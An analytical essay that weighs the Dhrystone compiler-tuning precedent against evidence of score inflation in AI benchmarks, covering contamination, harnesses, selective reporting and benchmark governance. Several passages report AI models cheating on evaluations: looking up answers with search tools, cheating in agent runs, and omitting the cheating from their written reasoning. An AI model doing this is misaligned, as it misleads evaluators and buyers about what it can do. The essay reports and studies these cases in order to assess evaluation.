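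LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, so the result is not evidence of how people would vote on the Arena. That is a fair objection to quoting 112% as an Arena gain. But LMArena itself had published ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. That correlation comes from comparing models in general and may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena conversations.

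The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a poor check, since nobody would expect practice at conversation to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about law or biology. A better check would be to ask people outside the Arena to compare the three models on their own everyday questions. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that Arena data can help a lot on Arena-like questions, but not how much of the improvement other users would notice.

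### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Readers of a score also need to know who paid for the test and who has seen it. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it advertised a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from expert mathematicians. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release. By 19 January 2025, Epoch AI was facing public criticism for not disclosing the partnership sooner. OpenAI had agreed not to train o3 on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal.

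Readers who saw FrontierMath before the o3 announcement therefore could not have known that a company whose models it would test had paid for it. The agreement about training also implies that OpenAI could see at least some of the problems. That access, which its competitors presumably lacked, would make even an honest comparison uneven.

Branford and Kraft argue that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This claim goes further than their evidence, which shows a concealed conflict of interest but no sign that OpenAI broke its promise. Even a written ban on training would not have been enough, because OpenAI could still have used the test to choose between candidate models. The most useful evidence would be o3's score on a new version of the test that OpenAI had never seen.

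### Agent scores without the test conditions

By 2026 most of the scores that labs advertised were for agents, models that use tools and work through many steps. These scores depend heavily on the harness. Reiter (2025), apparently the same Ehud Reiter who defended tuning for Dhrystone in 1988, described an early dispute in a blog post. An outside tester ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter thought OpenAI's changes to the test "could perhaps be justified" but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

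In September 2026 four companies announced new models in the same week and quoted scores on DeepSWE, the set of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie points out that these figures look like a leaderboard but come from separate tests under conditions the companies only partly disclosed. With one attempt at each task, chance alone would typically move a score by about 4 points, so the order of the top three is almost no evidence of which model is better.

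The companies also used figures from other sources in their comparison tables. Google and Meta took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and said so. Whole rows of numbers in OpenAI's table matched Anthropic's, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a company may search for the best settings for its own model, run it at maximum effort, and compare it with a rival's older result at a lower setting.

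The effect can be as large as the differences between competing models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic and Google listed Opus 5 at 75.4%, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. An earlier research team raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a coding test by 10.7 points by changing only the harness. Reporting the best result from many settings also inflates the score by chance, as picking the best of 27 variants does. If repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of 2 points, a company that tries 10 equally good settings and reports the best will overstate the score by about 3 points on average.

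An agent score reported without the harness, number of attempts and effort setting is as hard to interpret as a Dhrystone score reported without the compiler and version. Labs that already use footnotes to warn about memorisation could easily add these details.

### Tests that disappear from the tables

Developers also choose which tests to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no published scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test, for any of four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Both tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, which is a good reason to drop them.

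However, dropping old tests makes it harder to compare leading models with others. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions than the older tests, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. But it scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, and a reader who saw only those results might think it was close to the frontier. Sarvam's developer published all three scores, so in this case readers could find the gap.

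A score may be missing because the developer never ran the test or because it disliked the result. Agarwal and Jain could not tell which from the public record. Ho and colleagues compared advertised and unadvertised benchmarks to look for the effects of such choices, but they had too few tests to detect a moderate effect.

Companies can also leave competitors out of the comparisons they publish. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it did not say how the model compared with the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune. An outside coding leaderboard ranked the model below both companies' flagship models.

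## Where the comparison with compilers holds and where it fails

The table compares the three compiler cases with the AI ones.

| Case | Who acted | Property of the test used | Intent shown? | Measured inflation | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhrystone string copy | Writers of an unnamed C compiler | Constant, word-aligned strings | Probably | 20–30% | Textbook supplement described a compiler option |
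| matrix300 | IBM and other vendors | One line of code took 99% of the time | Yes | Little or none, though the overall score rose 17–25% | Separate scores for each program |
| xalancbmk | Intel's compiler team | The program's own code and data | Probably | About 9% (speed) or 4% (rate) | SPEC ruling; original discovery unclear |
| ImageNet photographs | Many research groups | Same test images reused for years | No | Probably a small part of an 11–14 point drop | New photographs |
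| GSM8K word problems | Developers of mostly small models | Published questions or close imitations | No | Up to 22%, almost none for frontier models | Fresh copy |
| DeepSWE coding tasks | Unclear; DeepSeek and Moonshot models affected | Fixed requirements and starting code | No | 21–23%, if the altered tasks are no harder | Altered tasks |
| Practice for MMLU and GSM8K | Developers of models from late 2023 on | Question type and answer format | In part | None expected on new questions of the same type | Equal practice for all models |
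| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | OpenAI | 300 public training puzzles | Yes, disclosed and allowed | Unknown | OpenAI's own disclosure |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Public fixes and documentation | No | Perhaps 8% | Models reproduced unstated names and old fixes |
| VoxPopuli speeches | Developers of six speech models | Errors in the official transcripts | No | Up to 0.9 points of word error rate | Models repeated the errors |
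| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Meta | Voters' tastes | Yes | None, but customers could not get the version that ranked second | Launch notes, then new votes |

In all three compiler cases, someone evidently targeted the test deliberately, and in the Dhrystone case there is evidence linking that intent to inflated scores. So far, most of the AI cases have evidence of intent or inflation, but not both. The clearest evidence of intent concerns ARC-AGI and Llama 4, where nobody has measured any inflation. In the cases with measured inflation, such as GSM8K and the speech models, there is no proof that anyone meant to cause it.

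The circumstances are still similar. Almost every case began with a fixed test that anyone could study, and a better score was worth money or prestige. Workstation makers advertised Dhrystone MIPS. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who helped run the equal-practice experiment, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology chief executives now recite their models' MMLU scores to shareholders.

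The tests also had conditions that are rare in real work. Dhrystone's string always had 30 characters, and the bugs in SWE-bench Verified already had published fixes. The length of the next word someone types into a text editor isn't known in advance, and a customer's new bug has no published fix. The precedent therefore fits well on motive and opportunity, but less well on how scores become inflated, how much of a gain is false, and who can do anything about it.

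### Inflation without intent

Compilers had a special case for Dhrystone's string copy because an engineer chose to write one, and an engineer who declined would have produced an honest score. Developers of language models collect text in bulk and may unintentionally include any test that people have copied around the web. Hardt points out that testers therefore neither know nor control what a model saw in training.

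Suppose a share *p* of developers aim at a test, and aiming inflates the score with probability *a*. Suppose also that a score comes out inflated with probability *b* when nobody aims at the test. Then

share of inflated scores = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

For a special case written by hand, *b*, the chance that a developer who does not aim at the test gets an inflated score anyway, is close to zero. If a fifth of developers aim at the test and nine in ten of them succeed, about 18% of scores are inflated. If *b* is instead one half, the share is 58%, and most of the inflated scores belong to developers who did not aim at the test. These numbers are invented, but they show why the honesty of developers matters less for language models than it did for compilers.

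Models can also find answers during the test. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Scale AI had caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. NIST argues that a solution can undermine a test's validity by violating the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule.

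Accidental exposure probably has a smaller effect than deliberate tuning. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data and showed almost no drop on the fresh copy. In the 2023 experiment, deliberately training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions raised its scores to GPT-4's level. Collecting training data in bulk therefore makes inflated scores more likely than one would expect from the compiler precedent, but the inflation is usually smaller than a determined developer could achieve.

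### How far practice carries over

The largest difference is in how much of the gain is real. One way to express it is as a transfer ratio:

*t* = gain on unseen work / gain on the test

If *t* is 0, the whole gain is specific to the test. If *t* is 1, the unseen work benefits just as much.

The string trick applied to at most 0.3% of real string copies. It would speed up a program that spends a tenth of its time copying strings by about 0.02%, compared with 20% to 30% for Dhrystone, so *t* is about 0.001. Some compiler improvements were broader. The Pascal compiler with faster procedure calls gained 70% on Dhrystone and 20% on a large real program, so its *t* is about 0.29.

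Training on mathematics can do much better. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models for one pass through a set of practice problems, the models gained 22 points on GSM8K, a test whose questions they had not practised. For new word problems of that kind, *t* should be close to 1. Even the models that lost the most on the fresh copy of GSM8K could apply most of what they had learned to new problems, where Yi-6B-Chat kept 82% of its score and Math-Shepherd kept 91%.

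The ratio depends on which unseen work matters to the buyer. Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU, but by less than one point when testers asked the same questions without listing the options. The lead would probably remain on a new multiple-choice test, so *t* would be near 1. For someone who asks questions in ordinary sentences, *t* is below 0.14. A fresh copy of the test could therefore show no inflation even if that person got almost none of the advertised improvement.

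Open mathematical problems are a kind of unseen work much further from the public tests, and they have no known answer that could leak. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Fortnow (October 2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many earlier results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated the literature would have been more likely to give the wrong answer.

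These proofs rule out the idea that AI models can only recall solved problems, but they don't show that any particular benchmark score is accurate. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. A model that succeeds on 9% of open problems could score 95% on a school test with or without help from leaked answers. Skills may also transfer to new problems unusually well in mathematics, because a computer can check many of the answers and so supply almost unlimited practice. The same degree of transfer shouldn't be assumed for legal advice.

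Tuning a model to a mathematics test will often make it better at mathematics in general, whereas tuning a compiler to Dhrystone's string produced almost nothing that customers could use. This difference considerably weakens the prediction.

### Reading a compiler and reading a model

An engineer who suspects a compiler of being tuned to a benchmark can read the instructions it produces. Eight word moves in a row with no check for a null byte would reveal the string trick. The engineer can also measure the gain from an optimisation directly by turning it off and rerunning the program. SPEC's rules for CPU2026 rely on such comparisons.

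A developer can't switch off what a model learned from 300 puzzles or from Django's release notes. It would have to train another version without that material, which could be very expensive, and the two versions might still differ in other ways. Most estimates of how much AI scores are inflated therefore come from comparing scores on different tests, where a gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty or chance.

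Researchers have some partial substitutes. Lebryk and colleagues removed one pattern of activity from three speech models and cut their repeated transcript errors by more than 80%. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute says its staff read transcripts of models' actions to keep cheating out of published results, but that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

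Being able to read a compiler's code gave only limited protection against tuning. Weicker could not verify the rumours of Dhrystone switches without access to the compilers, and SPEC added its public warning about Intel's optimisation 22 months after Intel had built an affected compiler. Once someone finds a special case in a compiler, though, it is hard to dispute. A model's developer can nearly always offer an innocent explanation, and it may be true. Inflated scores are therefore likely to last longer with models, which raises the prediction.

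In a test, a model may also find a shortcut that nobody built. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all tested in November 2026. This also raises the prediction, by an amount that varies greatly between models.

### Many tests, some of them private

Dhrystone gave buyers one number from one short program. AI developers usually report results from several tests, which should reduce the effect of tuning to any one of them, as it did in SPEC's suites. If a developer averages ten tests with equal scores and inflates one score by 20%, the average rises by only 2%.

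That calculation assumes the other nine scores are sound. A compiler writer had to find a separate trick for each program, but one crawl of the web can contain all ten tests. Practice on command-line tasks might also raise several coding scores at once. If all ten scores are inflated by 20%, so is the average. A long table of public scores is therefore weaker protection than SPEC's ten programs were, though it is better than a single number.

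Developers can use private tests to avoid fooling themselves. Koyejo observes in *Compass and certificate* that a team that misreads a score during development usually suffers the consequences itself, such as a wasted training cycle. A lab deciding which of two models to keep has a strong reason to want an accurate answer, regardless of what its marketing department wants to publish.

But private tests don't necessarily correct the public numbers. MIPS Computer Systems had a private collection of larger programs in 1988, and its Dhrystone ratings were still 20% to 48% higher than the company's own ratings. Private tests make a lab less likely to spend years on false progress without noticing, but they do much less to reduce the inflation in the scores that buyers see.

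Tests held by outsiders are more useful to buyers. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, although Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes that the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend public investment in this kind of testing. They propose tests that change every month and strict controls on access to unpublished questions, with the work based outside the leading labs. They warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction and review, so it is better treated as a survey of known proposals than as new evidence.

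### Nobody can void a score

SPEC can refuse to publish a result, demand the records behind it and order a new test. No organisation has that authority over AI scores in general. Leaderboard operators can change their own rules, as LMArena and Hugging Face have done, but a developer can still run a public test itself and publish the score in a launch announcement. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores but could not require other developers to do the same.

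Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI provided models and other material, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR still reported detecting more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable. An evaluator can't withdraw a developer's measurement, though it can decline to endorse its own, as METR did here.

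Koyejo notes that certificates of fitness exist for narrow, regulated products such as medical devices and aircraft. There is no general certificate for what an AI system can do in open-ended use. A company can try a model on a small project before relying on it, but a regulator may need evidence before anyone uses the system. The regulator also has to expect developers to optimise for any threshold it writes into a rule. Branford and Kraft point out that the European Union's AI Act already calls for benchmarking the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

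The lack of an authority over AI testing is a reason to expect more score inflation than with SPEC's tests, which replaced Dhrystone. It changes the prediction very little compared with Dhrystone in the late 1980s, because nobody enforced Weicker's rules either.

SPEC also had limited power in practice, since it flagged the Intel results but did not correct them. An AI equivalent could not order a lab to delete what a model had learned, so it would help most if it could require developers to disclose their test conditions and rerun a test on new questions.

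### Critics of benchmarks

Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that the harm comes from normal practices that each developer can defend individually. A lab picks training data that resembles a coding test, reports the tests on which it does best, and advertises the results because its competitors do. These practices can make the scores poor evidence even if nobody lies.

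Journalists also use leaderboards to describe progress, and companies use them to choose models. Winning brings trust and influence, mostly to labs that can already afford to compete. If outsiders can't distinguish honest scores from inflated ones, they have reason to discount both, and careful developers get little credit. This is the strongest reason to think that gaming benchmarks damages evaluation itself, as well as a few published scores.

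A different criticism would apply even if nobody tuned models to benchmarks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a finite set of questions cannot represent "language understanding" in general, because every dataset reflects particular choices and a particular setting. They compare general AI benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

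This criticism explains how benchmark results can mislead buyers with little or no inflation, as the matrix300 results did. A model could do equally well on MMLU and on a perfect fresh copy, and a buyer would still learn little about how it handles a confused customer. But Raji and colleagues object to broad claims based on benchmarks, without denying that benchmarks are useful, and a buyer who only wants to know whether a model can fix Python bugs needs a much narrower claim.

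Evaluation is still useful when public tests are gamed, and a public score inflated by gaming is a reason to test again under better conditions. Almost everything known about score inflation comes from other evaluations, including the fresh copy of GSM8K and the new Parliament recordings. These had flaws too, but they could distinguish Phi-2 from GPT-4o and repeated transcript errors from accurate transcription.

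### Hardt's defence

Hardt lists the complaints that benchmarks invite gaming, reward narrow research and poorly predict performance elsewhere, and writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances. According to Quanta Magazine, he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

His explanation is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. Recht and colleagues found this with their new photographs, and Hardt adds evidence from tests that differed much more from each other. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10's ten classes of tiny images as on ImageNet, and ImageNet's rankings carry over to many other datasets.

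The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Memorised ImageNet photographs could not have produced that result, because every model had new training data as well as new test images. Developers who had spent years trying to raise ImageNet scores had therefore found better designs.

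Rankings survive inflation when it is fairly even or when the models are far apart. Suppose model A is truly better than model B by *g* points, and their scores contain *i*ᴬ and *i*ᴮ points of inflation. The public test puts them in the wrong order only if

*i*ᴮ − *i*ᴬ > *g*

AlexNet and the best model in Recht's study were 26 points apart on the original ImageNet test, so only a difference in score inflation of more than 26 points could have reversed their order. The top three DeepSWE scores announced in September 2026 were within two points of one another, so a two-point difference in inflation could have reversed any pair. Hardt's defence is therefore much stronger for comparing models across a decade of research than for choosing between the current leading models.

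On GSM8K, a public test of grade-school mathematics, Math-Shepherd scored 82.6% and Claude 3 Opus 80.2%, but on the fresh copy Math-Shepherd fell behind, with 75.4% against 82.4%. A buyer who chose the model with the higher public score would have picked the one that did worse on new problems. The grader and prompt affected some models' scores in that study, so the exact margins are uncertain.

Hardt recognises that language models have weakened his argument. ImageNet-era developers all trained on the same data, whereas a worse language model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes giving every model the same practice before ranking it, as he and his colleagues did for MMLU and GSM8K. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones. Hardt doubts, too, that AI judges can replace people in evaluating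 frontier models. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Ian Walsh of MIPS Technologies made a rougher version of Hardt's argument when he said that everyone knew the same Dhrystone tricks. ARM's experiments cast doubt on that claim. AI rankings also depend on the assumption that tuning is roughly equal, which was false for the speech models on VoxPopuli.

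Koyejo thinks the critics and defenders are mostly discussing different uses of a score. A developer can use it to see whether a model is improving, even if its level is somewhat wrong, but a buyer or regulator who asks whether a model is good enough needs a level they can rely on. Koyejo cites interviews in which people in all settings used benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

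The distinction is helpful, though Koyejo doesn't claim that the compass always works. He calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks", and warns that uneven training for a test can send a whole field in the wrong direction. Hardt's evidence is reassuring about long-run progress, but it offers little help in judging whether a published score of 80% is inflated.

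### What a single precedent can support

People remember Dhrystone because compiler writers exploited it. Benchmarks that went largely unexploited make duller stories and seldom appear in textbooks as warnings. Because of this selection, the episode is very weak evidence of how often developers exploit benchmarks.

Suppose there have been 50 well-known computing benchmarks, and each had a chance *q* of attracting serious tuning. The probability that at least one did is

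1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

If *q* is 5%, this is 92%, and if *q* is 50%, it is almost 100%. A person who hears one famous story therefore learns almost nothing about which value is right, because such a story was likely either way. Picking a benchmark at random and finding that developers had tuned to it would be far better evidence, because that is ten times as likely when *q* is 50% as when it is 5%.

The SPEC cases don't solve this problem, but we do know how many programs each suite contained. SPEC89 had ten, and one became notorious. Intel's optimisation affected one of the ten programs in each of two suites. SPEC may have missed other special cases, so we can't use one in ten as an estimate of how common tuning was. But the figure is evidence against the idea that compiler writers raised every available score by 30%.

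The size of the Dhrystone gain, like its frequency, does not generalize. It depended on how much of its time Dhrystone spent copying a string, and nothing about a language model's training would lead to the same number. Yi-6B-Chat's inflation on GSM8K was 22%, but the match with Dhrystone is a coincidence. The median model in the same study lost only 1.7 points.

Hardt's argument is open to a similar objection. ImageNet is famous because it worked, and many forgotten benchmarks may have failed to help researchers make progress. He admits that the success of benchmarks is more a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson. The difference is that he can cite replications that tested whether ImageNet's rankings held up elsewhere and could have found that they didn't.

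The compiler precedent deserved some weight before anyone had tested AI models for inflated scores. It showed that skilled engineers would exploit a fixed public test when the score helped sell their product, and that the false part of the gain could be large. Direct measurements of AI models have now replaced it as the main evidence. Zhang and colleagues reported results for all 63 of their models, including those whose scores didn't drop, so their sample is much less selective than a case remembered because it was a scandal.

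A simple calculation shows how quickly the precedent loses influence. Treat the compiler episode and a direct measurement as two independent estimates of inflation, with errors that follow bell curves. If their standard deviations are *S* for the precedent and *s* for the measurement, the best combined estimate gives the precedent a weight of

*s*² / (*s*² + *S*²)

Suppose we estimate 25% inflation from Dhrystone, with an uncertainty of 20 points because compilers and models differ so much, and measure 2% with a fresh copy, with an uncertainty of 4 points. The Dhrystone estimate then gets a weight of 4%, and the combined estimate is 2.9%. For the altered coding tasks, the measurement might be 22%, with an uncertainty of 10 points. The Dhrystone estimate then gets a weight of 20%, but the combined estimate is 22.6%, a difference from 22% too small for any buyer to detect.

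The uncertainties in this example are guesses. Published measurements are also biased, because researchers tend to look where they expect to find contamination, and large drops attract more attention than small ones. Correcting for that would require a better sample of AI tests. More compiler stories would not help, because they don't show which AI tests researchers have ignored.

When a new benchmark has no fresh copy yet, a reader has to rely on comparisons with other benchmarks, and Dhrystone is seldom the closest. For a new coding test, the results on SWE-bench Verified and the altered DeepSWE tasks are closer because they come from the same kind of system doing the same kind of work. For a new test of school mathematics, the fresh copy of GSM8K is the obvious place to start.
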